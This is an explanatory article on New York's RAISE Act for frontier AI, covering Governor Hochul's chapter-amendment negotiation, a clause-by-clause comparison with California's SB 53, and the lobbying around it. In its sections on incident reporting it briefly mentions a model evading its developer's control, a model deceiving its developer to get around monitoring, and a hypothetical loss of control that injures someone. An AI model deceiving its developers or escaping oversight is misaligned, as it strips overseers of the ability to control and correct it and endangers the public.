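# Kathy Hochul and New York's RAISE Act on Frontier AI

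## How did the RAISE Act become law?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law that requires the companies building the most powerful artificial intelligence systems to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat who has led New York since August 2021, signed it on 19 December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York became the second state, after California, to regulate such systems. Hochul signed only after the legislature promised to replace most of the bill's text, and the replacement became law on 27 March 2026.

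Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. They wanted developers to guard against a short list of extreme harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or committing serious crimes with no human directing it. The bill's stated purpose, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), was to require safety reports for powerful models "in order to limit critical harm."

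As amended, the law applies to frontier models, defined as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including those used in later fine-tuning. California's counterpart, SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Hochul used its wording as her counteroffer to the New York legislature.

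### How a New York governor bargains over a finished bill

The journalist Rebecca Lewis (2023) explains that after both houses in Albany pass a bill, lawmakers generally hold it until the governor's office asks for it, so that her staff can review the text and negotiate. Once she receives the bill, the governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If she does neither, it becomes law. At the end of the year, bills that she has not acted on or never received fall under a thirty-day rule, and they die if she does not act, which is known as a pocket veto. Andrews notes in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that this would have happened to the RAISE Act if Hochul had let 2025 end without acting on it.

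The governor cannot edit a bill the legislature has passed, but she can offer to sign it in return for later changes. New Yorkers call this a chapter amendment, because each bill she signs becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws. Her office proposes changes and negotiates them with the sponsors and legislative leaders. If they agree, she signs the original bill as passed, and legislative leaders then introduce a second bill containing the changes, usually when the next session opens in January. The second bill has to go through both houses and back to the governor because, according to willstrustsestates.info's *What is a chapter amendment in New York*, a signature fixes the text and nobody can revise it informally. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says the changes can be technical or can dilute the bill heavily.

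Much of the governor's leverage comes from deciding on bills late in the year. In spring, sponsors who dislike her terms can amend a bill and call another vote. By December, legislators have gone home, and after a veto the sponsors must either win two-thirds of each house for an override or start again with a new bill in January. Hochul vetoed bills often enough to make the threat credible. On the day she signed the RAISE Act, City & State (2025) reported that she had approved 713 bills that year and vetoed 140, roughly one in six. David Carlucci, a former state senator, advises businesses and advocacy groups that a bill's passage in Albany is often the start of a second process.

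The governor's leverage has limits, though. Once the ten-day clock is running, delay works against her, since a bill she ignores becomes law unamended. If she signs, she has to trust the legislature to pass the second bill. Nothing obliges it to, and the majority or the governor may change first. Reinvent Albany, a watchdog group, found in *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023) that the promise was kept after one change of majority. When Democrats took the State Senate from Republicans in 2019, the new legislature passed six chapter amendments to bills from the year before, all of which had drawn almost no opposition. The group knew of no governor who had signed amendments requested by a predecessor.

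### From introduction to delivery

Bores's bill entered the Assembly on 5 March 2025, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker page *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. Gounardes introduced the Senate version on 27 March and amended it on 3 June and again on 9 June. The sponsors made concessions before Hochul had any formal role. Bores's original memo had listed four requirements for AI companies, and by the final vote the bill no longer contained two of them, outside review of safety plans and protection for whistleblowers.

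The bill then cleared the legislature in one day, 12 June. The Senate Rules Committee approved it 20 to 0 and the full Senate passed it 58 to 1, according to the action log in PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. The Assembly substituted the Senate's bill for its own, passed it and sent it back the same day. The Senate cosponsors included two Republicans, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, so the bill Hochul had to consider had bipartisan support.

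The bill then did not formally move for almost six months. Late in that period, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* cited sources who expected serious negotiations with the governor to begin within weeks and expected her to sign the bill by early January at the latest.

California's enactment of SB 53 changed the negotiation more than any other event. When New York's legislators voted in June, no state had a law on frontier models. By the time Hochul took up the bill, Newsom had signed SB 53, and the leading developers would have to comply with it from 1 January whatever New York did. Hochul therefore had a finished alternative that another Democratic governor had already approved. Whether or not she waited for that reason, the delay helped the side that wanted a lighter law.

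### The redline and the stalemate

The legislature delivered the bill to Hochul on Tuesday, 9 December. The same day she sent back a redline, a marked-up copy of the bill showing the changes she wanted. Lapowsky broke the news in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, citing two people who had reviewed the document. They said Hochul wanted to replace the entire text with SB 53's language, with minimal changes. Sources gave Axios much the same account in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) provided the firmest confirmation, as its reporter had viewed the proposal on 11 December and found that it closely mirrored the California law. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, gave Axios a statement about "common-sense laws" and the governor's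 commitment to advancing AI responsibly, but did not mention the rewrite.

Axios's source said the ten-day period began when Hochul returned her redline. Legally, it begins when the bill is delivered to the governor, but both happened on the same Tuesday, so the deadline was the same. The American Prospect reported it as 19 December.

The redline dropped, among other things, the bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it gave companies 15 days to report an incident instead of the legislature's 72 hours. The two sides then seemed stuck. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Hochul treated her proposal as a best offer, while the legislators could not accept weakening the bill so much. MultiState adds that she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if she did not get the California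 text. This report is secondhand but plausible, since a veto was her only real alternative to a deal. During this standoff, on 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws.

The two sides reached agreement in the final week. In a statement in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, Bores credited talks that week among himself, Gounardes and the governor. Hochul had spent weeks settling chapter amendments with lawmakers, and WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025) counted more than 100 bills that she acted on before the new year. The compromise on the RAISE Act kept SB 53 as its base but restored several of the sponsors' terms, including the 72-hour deadline.

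So the "best offer" was not final. The law started from the document Hochul preferred, which settled most of its content, but she then conceded particular points. A veto would have left New York with no frontier AI law, which neither she nor the sponsors said they wanted, so the sponsors probably had more room to negotiate than the stalemate had suggested.

### What Hochul gave as her reasons

Hochul signed the bill on Friday, 19 December, the last day she could. It became Chapter 699 of the Laws of 2025, and she filed Approval Memorandum 76 with it. In an approval memorandum, a New York governor briefly explains why she is signing a bill and, if there is a deal, what the legislature has agreed to change.

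In the passage that Berman and Oberfield reproduce, Hochul objected that the legislature's version placed sweeping duties on the makers of large models "without adequate specificity." She wrote that she and the legislature had agreed on "certain clarifications." Developers would publish AI frameworks with standardized criteria and report critical safety incidents to a new state office within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her closing line: "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill."

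The bill's text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), gives the objection some support. It required developers to implement "appropriate safeguards" against an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and barred them from deploying a model that created such a risk, but it did not specify how much risk was unreasonable. A company facing a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation had fair grounds to ask what the threshold was.

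Other parts of the bill were specific, with numerical thresholds for computing power, training cost, deaths and damages, and a deadline in hours. The replacement text is more specific mainly about what companies must document. It lists ten subjects that a large developer's published framework must cover, but leaves the developer to define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous. New York gave up trying to state in law when a model was too dangerous to release. Trying to define "unreasonable risk" instead of deleting it could also have addressed Hochul's worry about vagueness, though no agreed definition exists.

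The word "clarifications" also understates the change, since the amending bill repeals the whole article and enacts a new one. The memorandum is a poor guide to who wanted what. Hochul listed 72-hour reporting among the agreement's additions, but the legislature's bill already had a 72-hour deadline, and her redline would have extended it to 15 days.

### Why the signed text was not the agreed text

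A governor can sign only what both houses have passed, so Hochul's signature enacted the June bill unchanged. For the next three months, the law contained the deployment ban and penalties of up to $30 million, while the governor's office described a law with neither.

The difference between the enacted text and the agreed revisions confused even specialists. On 5 January 2026, Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned that the revisions were not yet part of the enacted text. Four days later, Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026) summarized the December text as the law, including the $100 million spending threshold that the deal was about to remove. The summary matched the statute, but a company that based its compliance program on it would have prepared for the wrong rules.

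Bores introduced the amending bill in the Assembly on 6 January, the day before the 2026 session opened, and Gounardes introduced the Senate version, S8828, on 8 January. The Senate version passed the Assembly on 11 March, reached Hochul on 20 March and became Chapter 96 of the Laws of 2026 when she signed it on 27 March, according to the log in BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

The law firms also disagreed about when the Act would start. Berman and Oberfield expected it to be enforceable 90 days after the December signing. Andrews gave 1 January 2027. Alston & Bird gave 19 March 2026 in one version of its client note and 1 January 2027 in another. Each date is correct for one of the two texts of the Act. Section 3 of the bill Hochul signed in December set the start at the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026. The later date comes from the amendments, which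 had only been promised until 27 March.

On the face of the statutes, the legislature's original bill, including its deployment ban and $10 million penalties, was in force in New York from 19 March 2026 until Hochul signed the second bill, S8828, on 27 March. Section 3 of S8828 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) replaced the ninety-day rule with a date of 1 January 2027. Under section 5, that change took effect immediately, while the repeal of the old article and the text replacing it take effect on the new date. S8828 has no clause that applies the change retroactively to 19 March.

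The drafters presumably expected the amending bill to become law before the original Act took effect. They wrote the new effective date into the bill in January, and both houses had passed it by 11 March, but it reached the governor one day after the original Act had taken effect. The gap seems to have posed little legal risk, because only the attorney general could sue under the Act, and a suit over the eight days it was in effect would have meant enforcing a text that both houses had already voted to repeal. No version of the Act has been in operation since 27 March. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date the amended law takes effect.

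## What did Hochul's amendments change, and how does the law compare with California's SB 53?

The legislature's bill would have limited which models a company could release. After Hochul's amendments, the law governs what a company must publish and report. Most of its wording now matches SB 53, and the differences mainly concern how fast companies must report incidents and how much authority the state has over those companies.

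The bill that passed in June 2025 is S6953-B. The amended law, which will be Article 44-B of the General Business Law, comes from S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026). *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, reproduces the California statute. The public knows about the governor's redline from journalists who received a copy, including those at City & State, which published *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). Their accounts do not cover whistleblowers, the agency in charge or rulemaking. Since the redline was nearly a copy of SB 53, it probably followed that law on the harm threshold and audits too.

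| | Legislature's bill | Governor's redline | Amended law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Main duties for frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Some duties for all frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); main duties for those with revenue over $500 million | Same as amended law |
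| Harm threshold | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | Probably as in SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same as amended law |
| Ban on deployment | Yes, if the model creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None | None |
| Incident reporting | 72 hours from learning of the incident, or of facts supporting a reasonable belief in it | 15 days, or sooner if death is imminent | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts supporting a reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
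| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million; large frontier developers only | $1 million per violation; large frontier developers only |
| Distilled models | Included if computing cost over $5 million | No special rule | No special rule | No special rule |
| Audits | Not required | Probably not required | Not required | Not required |
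| Whistleblowers | No provision | Not reported | No provision | Ban on retaliation; anonymous channel at large developers |
| Overseeing body | Attorney general and homeland security division | Not reported | Office within DFS; attorney general sues | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general sues |
| Rulemaking power | None | Not reported | Broad, including new reporting duties | Narrow: may accept equivalent federal reporting rules |

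### Why commentators disagree about audits and whistleblowers

The bill went through three printed versions. New York State Senate records show that the first, from March 2025, required an annual independent audit and barred retaliation against employees who reported dangers. The second, S6953-A, kept both provisions, but the sponsors cut them from the third, S6953-B, which passed.

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, lists both provisions as part of the original Act and attributes their removal to Hochul's amendments. Its description fits S6953-A, including a $5 million cost test for developers that the final print had dropped. *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also cites an A print as the version passed, in a footnote. MultiState gives the correct order of events and reports that Bores dropped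 the whistleblower section because his office believed New York's Labor Law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

So the sponsors removed these protections, although the final deal also left out the whistleblower chapter that California had enacted. That chapter protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of them shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. S8828 repeats most of SB 53's legislative findings but omits the finding that whistleblower protections are a key instrument of transparency.

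New York and California both require large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a model. A company could presumably comply by reporting that none did. Another New York bill would regulate outside verifiers and bar developers from tying a verifier's pay to its findings.

### The ban on releasing dangerous models

Under the legislature's bill, the attorney general could have sought an injunction as well as a fine to enforce the deployment ban, so a court could have ordered a company to withhold or withdraw a model. The amended law has no deployment ban, no general duty to install safeguards and no injunction clause, though it preserves remedies under other laws.

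Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. This is somewhat overstated, because the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge.

The law now requires a large frontier developer to report on a model's catastrophic risk and to comply with its own published framework. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow the framework. For example, a company would break the law if its framework ruled out releasing any model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons and it released one anyway. MultiState slightly understates the law when it says that only the report is now required.

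But the company chooses the threshold and can change it. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. As the text stands, a company could apparently loosen a threshold, release the model and publish its reasons a few weeks later. SB 53 has the same 30-day rule. On 15 May 2026 Gounardes introduced S10456, which would require the DFS office to set minimum standards for these frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk," according to the New York State Senate's summary (2026).

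The amendments also reduced the state's access to company documents. Under the legislature's bill, officials could ask for a company's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required, and the company had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The amended law requires public summaries of risk assessments but lets developers redact trade secrets and security details. Developers must keep the unredacted material for five years, but the law gives the state no express right to see it.

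### From training cost to revenue

The legislature measured a developer by its spending on computing power, counting only the final training run of each frontier model, priced at published cloud rates. Hochul's redline, the amended law and SB 53 use revenue instead. City & State explained the objection that AI companies can raise billions from investors and build advanced models while earning little or nothing.

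The legislature's bill would have applied in full to a start-up with $50 million in annual revenue that spent $150 million on the final training run of one model and used more than 10^26 operations. The start-up would have needed a safety protocol, safeguards and test records, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A first violation could have cost it $10 million, a fifth of its annual revenue.

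Under the amended law, the same start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one. Before releasing the model, it must publish a short transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not need to have a frontier AI framework or file a disclosure statement. Section 1427 allows penalties only against large frontier developers, so the attorney general could not fine the start-up under the Act for violating the duties that do apply to it.

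SB 53 treats the company in much the same way but allows 15 days for incident reports. Its ban on retaliation applies to frontier developers of every size, so an employee could sue the company for retaliation in California. According to Lapowsky, the company would have been exempt from the major provisions under the redline. The text borrowed from SB 53 would presumably have left it with that law's lighter duties.

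The result depends on who owns the start-up and how it spends the money. If a corporation with more than $500 million in revenue controls it, the amended law and SB 53 count that revenue and treat the start-up as a large frontier developer. If it spent the $150 million on two models at $75 million each, the legislature's bill would not have applied, because it covered only models costing more than $100 million. The amended law would still apply if either model used more than 10^26 operations. The Future of Privacy Forum is therefore right to call the bill's coverage only "potentially" broader. As computing gets cheaper, more models above 10^26 operations would have fallen below the bill's $100 million threshold.

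The amendments also dropped the clause on distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's output to reproduce much of its ability. Lapowsky reports that the clause was meant to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek, and one of her sources complained that the redline "let China off the hook." The clause was weaker than that complaint implies. It classed a distilled model as a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million, but the bill's duties fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million on frontier models in total. A company that made only $6 million distilled models would have needed 17 of them before the bill applied. The clause would mostly have affected smaller models from companies that were already large developers.

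Some early guides still listed distilled models as covered. One was *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026), which was based on reports of the deal before the final text was out. S8828 has no clause covering distilled models, although a distilled model that itself takes more than 10^26 operations to train would be covered like any other model.

### Which incidents companies must report

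The amendments broadened the definition of serious harm in some ways and narrowed it in others. The threshold for deaths and serious injuries fell from 100 to more than 50, and the law now includes harm from a model that evades its developer's control. However, the harm must now come from a single incident. The legislature's bill also covered conduct by a model acting alone that would amount to any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. For such conduct, the amended law and SB 53 list only murder, assault, extortion and theft, along with cyberattacks.

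The amendments more clearly narrowed the list of reportable incidents. The legislature's bill covered the theft or escape of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), the failure of safety controls and unauthorized use, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law and SB 53 require a report of unauthorized access to weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone stole a dangerous model but had not yet hurt anyone with it, the legislature's bill could have required a report, while the amended law would not.

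Lapowsky and City & State both reported that the redline required disclosure only once harm had occurred. That is true of three of the four kinds of incident in SB 53. The fourth, which developers must report even if nobody is hurt, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A source told Axios that the redline had dropped the duty to report security incidents. The source probably meant this narrower list, since The American Prospect found a 15-day reporting deadline in the same document.

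Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline, but accounts conflict on when the 72 hours begin. According to Hochul's approval memorandum, as Berman and Oberfield quote it, and Axios's report from the day of the signing, they begin when a company determines that an incident has occurred. According to City & State and the Future of Privacy Forum, they begin when the company reasonably believes one has occurred. Section 1422 contains both triggers, joined by "or." Counting from whichever comes first is safer. A company might argue that it can wait for the later one, but that reading would make the reasonable-belief clause pointless, because a company will usually have grounds for suspicion before it reaches a firm conclusion.

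Suppose a large frontier developer learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that it has probably lost control of a model and that someone has been injured as a result, but its engineers don't confirm this until 9 a.m. on Friday. Under the amended law, the developer must report to the DFS office by 9 a.m. on Thursday, a day before the confirmation. The legislature's bill would have set the same deadline if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm, but the report would have gone to the attorney general and the homeland security division.

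SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, but doesn't define the word. If discovery happened when the first signs appeared on Monday, the report is due 15 days later, on a Tuesday. If it happened when the engineers confirmed the facts, the company has until that Saturday, 19 days after the first signs. The redline would probably have worked the same way.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the amended law and SB 53 require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering it, which could mean by Tuesday morning. The redline also shortened its deadline when death was imminent. The legislature's bill had no emergency rule, so its deadline would have stayed at Thursday.

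Levi and colleagues note that Hochul's memorandum also allowed large developers to describe the limits of what they know about incidents involving models that unaffiliated third parties had modified. S8828 has no such clause. Its nearest provision lets a large frontier developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, and the legislature's bill already had a similar one.

### Smaller fines

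The amendments cut maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty is now 0.2 percent of that. The redline had capped the penalty for every violation at $1 million, as SB 53 does, so the higher maximum for repeat violations is a modest gain for the legislators.

The sponsors had already made concessions on penalties before Hochul was involved. Their March 2025 version set the maximum at 5 percent of the total computing cost of a developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15 percent after that. They later replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, which equal the March maximums for a developer that had spent $200 million. A developer that had spent $1 billion would have faced up to $50 million for a first violation under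 the March version and $10 million under the June version.

### What New York has that California lacks

Both states require large developers' frameworks to cover the same ten subjects. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The phrase "in detail" could help the attorney general argue that a vague framework does not comply, but the statute does not define "detail." Cooley expects that companies can still build one compliance program for both states, with some adjustments.

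The DFS office has much broader powers than its California counterparts. It can write rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including having developers send it their frameworks. Cooley notes that DFS already handles cyber incident reports from companies it supervises. In California, the Office of Emergency Services can make rules accepting equivalent federal incident reports, and the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. By default, developers in both states must submit assessments every three months of the risks from using their own models internally. A developer in California can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, but in New York the DFS office must agree to it.

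New York's requirement for disclosure statements appears in neither SB 53 nor the legislature's bill. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company must name only owners of 50 percent or more. Each must also give its business addresses and three contacts, and renew the statement at least every two years.

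Large frontier developers will also share the cost of running the office. The Act divides this cost "pro rata" without specifying the basis, so DFS will have to choose one, such as revenue or number of models. Under the codified text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day plus an amount equal to its unpaid assessments. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

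New York also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, and Empire AI, a public-private research consortium. SB 53 has no such exemptions.

Finally, New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state." The legislature's bill already had this limit, and SB 53 has no equivalent. MultiState and the Future of Privacy Forum think the limit could help the Act survive a challenge under the dormant commerce clause, the constitutional doctrine that limits states' power to discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce. A company could not easily argue that New York was regulating a model with no connection to the state.

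New York's territorial limit probably gives its law only a small advantage over California's. Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state, so a judge might interpret SB 53 as having a similar limit. New York's limit is also easy to meet, since a model offered to the public nationwide would be deployed partly in New York. The developer would then have to publish a framework and report incidents wherever it did the work, and could still argue that these requirements burden interstate commerce too heavily. The limit would not protect the law from federal preemption, because Congress can override a state law even if it applies only within the state.

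## Who tried to shape Hochul's decision, and how did they judge the result?

Supporters and opponents of the bill lobbied Hochul during the almost six months between the legislature's vote and her redline. Technology companies and investors wanted her to veto the bill or adopt California's wording. The sponsors, safety groups, labor groups and prominent researchers wanted her to sign the bill as it stood. Both sides also raised money for her 2026 re-election campaign.

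### The campaign against the bill

Transformer reported that the trade associations NetChoice and Chamber of Progress urged Hochul to veto the bill. Chamber of Progress wrote to her that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale." By early December, Alphabet and Meta were concentrating their New York lobbying spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

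The best-documented spending came from the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer found state records of the group's 2025 contracts with lobbying firms, worth more than $250,000. One contract, with J Strategies, covered "grassroots mobilization" through social media and online petitions. The group also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising, including almost $60,000 on Google ads about the RAISE Act that appeared more than 6 million times. Some of its Facebook ads gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor's office. Some of the money went toward fighting other New York AI bills, so the total overstates what the group spent on the RAISE Act.

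The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM as well as New York University and Cornell, ran a smaller campaign. Its ads, which began on 23 November, warned that the bill would stifle job growth. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) estimated that the group spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on the ads and that they may have reached more than two million people.

Julie Samuels, president of Tech:NYC, the city's main technology lobby, wanted the bill to follow California's law. She told City & State that two matching state laws would amount to a national standard. OpenAI also wanted the two laws to match. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026), the company's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said he and his colleagues had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the two governors.

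Leading the Future, a super PAC, had the most money. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but generally cannot give to candidates. The group's backers include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the Silicon Valley investor Ron Conway. It promised to spend $100 million on the 2026 midterm elections nationwide. In New York, it targeted Bores, who had announced his run for Congress in October 2025.

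### The campaign for it

Supporters had less money but more public backing. Transformer reported that they included labor groups, start-ups, investors and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. It also cited polling in which 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the bill. San Francisco Public Press (2026) reported that legislators had received 79 letters about the bill, 73 of them favorable.

Bores said he sent early drafts to the leading AI companies before introducing the bill, and that some engaged with its substance. He complained that Californian venture capital groups offered no detailed edits and then paid to kill the bill.

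On 12 December, three days after the redline, more than 150 parents wrote to Hochul urging her to sign the bill as passed. Some had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, published the letter. It overstated the bill's scope by giving a model that encourages self-harm in minors as an example of what the bill would keep off the market. The deployment ban covered only large-scale disasters.

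### Did money change her mind?

Hochul took money from people on both sides. On 3 October, a fundraiser that Bores co-hosted for her at a Manhattan restaurant brought in nearly $250,000 from a crowd that included AI experts and software engineers. San Francisco Public Press, citing The New York Times, also says she traveled to San Francisco to raise money with help from Conway and Samuels. Dayen, who covered the redline for The American Prospect, reported that Conway and Tech:NYC had both held recent fundraisers for her. Neither account gives a total for these events, so they don't show which side raised more.

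San Francisco Public Press also reports that Leading the Future itself donated to Hochul's campaign, but it gives no amount or source, and the other reporting on her fundraising does not repeat the claim. The outlet may have confused the super PAC with Conway, who backs it.

The claims about her motives rest on weaker evidence. One person who had seen the redline told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Dayen's unnamed sources suggested that Hochul had delayed acting on the bill to raise as much money as possible from both camps. Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* quotes Bores telling Rolling Stone that the campaign against him was "a message to the governor" that she might be next. Bores was well placed to judge, but he was also running for Congress as the candidate the AI industry wanted to stop.

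Devoe, Hochul's spokesperson, told Lapowsky that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions" and that the governor judged bills on their merits.

The timing does not establish whether Leading the Future influenced the redline. The group's first attack ad against Bores came out the same week as the redline, too late for the ad itself to explain much. But the group had announced in November that it would target him, so Hochul's office had known about the threat for weeks. And since the redline was mostly copied from SB 53, her staff could have drafted it quickly.

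Other facts don't fit well with the idea that donors bought the redline. The bill's own sponsor held the only fundraiser with a known total, and most of his text was then struck out. Lapowsky's sources said the redline went further than Tech:NYC had asked, since the group had preferred some of the legislature's wording to California's. In the final deal, Hochul also gave up the 15-day reporting deadline that opponents had fought hard to get, as the New York Law Journal (2025) noted.

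Ordinary lobbying is a better explanation than donations or fear. Lehane told Politico that Hochul and Newsom were especially sensitive to the risk that a strict law would reduce their states' share of the AI economy. He has an interest in exaggerating his influence, but one of his main opponents, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, agrees with him about it. Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had weakened New York's law, largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's. Hochul's spokespeople did not respond to Politico's request for comment.

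In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) thought Hochul probably chose SB 53 because it seemed less likely to provoke the industry. They also wrote that she had not explained the change publicly, which overlooks her approval memorandum, where she complained about vague duties.

### Reactions to the signing

The companies the law regulates were pleased. Lehane told The New York Times, in a comment Andrews reproduces, that OpenAI still preferred a federal standard but that the New York and California laws together were "a big step in the right direction." Anthropic, which had publicly supported California's SB 53, also welcomed similar rules in two large states. In Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), Samuels thanked Hochul and said alignment with California would reduce "patchwork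 policy."

The super PAC Leading the Future directed its best-known criticism, that the RAISE Act was an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws," at the legislature's bill. The rewrite removed much of what the industry disliked, but the group still spent millions of dollars against Bores in 2026.

The sponsors changed their tone once they had a deal. During the standoff, Gounardes wrote on X that New York could lead on AI safety or "cave" to large technology companies and venture capitalists. After the signing, he told City & State that "we have passed now the strongest law in the country." In January he was more candid, telling San Francisco Public Press that the governor's staff had insisted on California's model and that the sponsors had failed to talk them out of it. He added that he was happy with the outcome but intended to come back to the issue.

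Advocacy groups gave the law qualified approval at best. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, applauded both states but told Andrews that their laws should be "the starting point, not the finish line for legislation." Five months later, after seeing OpenAI take a different position in Illinois, Calvin complained that the company had weakened the law.

### Did California's minimum become a maximum?

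Supporters of aligning the two states' laws argue that developers sell the same models everywhere and need one set of rules. Hochul made this case when she signed the RAISE Act, calling the two laws "a unified benchmark." Phillips-Robins and Singer found some merit in the argument. In February 2026, the two states with frontier AI laws had nearly identical ones, not the many conflicting laws that opponents of state regulation had predicted.

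The companies wanted uniform rules at a level they had already accepted in California. The rules could also have become uniform at a stricter level, if New York had passed a stricter law and California had raised its own to match. In the meantime, a developer could often have met both laws by following the stricter one.

Critics therefore saw the redline as a way to stop states from going further. One of Lapowsky's sources said SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would "suddenly become the ceiling." Lapowsky compared the effort to the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws. The cases differ because a state without a privacy law leaves its residents unprotected, while SB 53 already binds the large developers wherever their users live. A copy in New York would mainly add a second attorney general who could punish violations. Another source saw little difference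 between signing such a copy and vetoing the bill.

Lehane has since confirmed to Politico that OpenAI modeled its plan on the privacy campaign. He said the company wanted large states to "mirror each other" until they had in effect created a national standard, an approach he calls "reverse federalism."

The sponsors argued that the law Hochul signed went beyond the copy of California's SB 53 she had proposed. Their joint press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), lists New York's additions, such as the 72-hour deadline and the new office. Bores said this proved that "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety." San Francisco Public Press judged the two laws nearly indistinguishable in effect, and calculated that the provisions New York borrowed matched about 95 percent of California's wording. That figure measures only the borrowed text, and the new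 office could matter a good deal if it uses its power to write rules. On the text alone, though, the critics are more accurate about what companies must do to make a model safe, because most of New York's additions concern reporting and oversight.

### What Illinois did next

Illinois was the first real test of whether other states would stop at California's level. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) described it as building on the California and New York laws. The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's.

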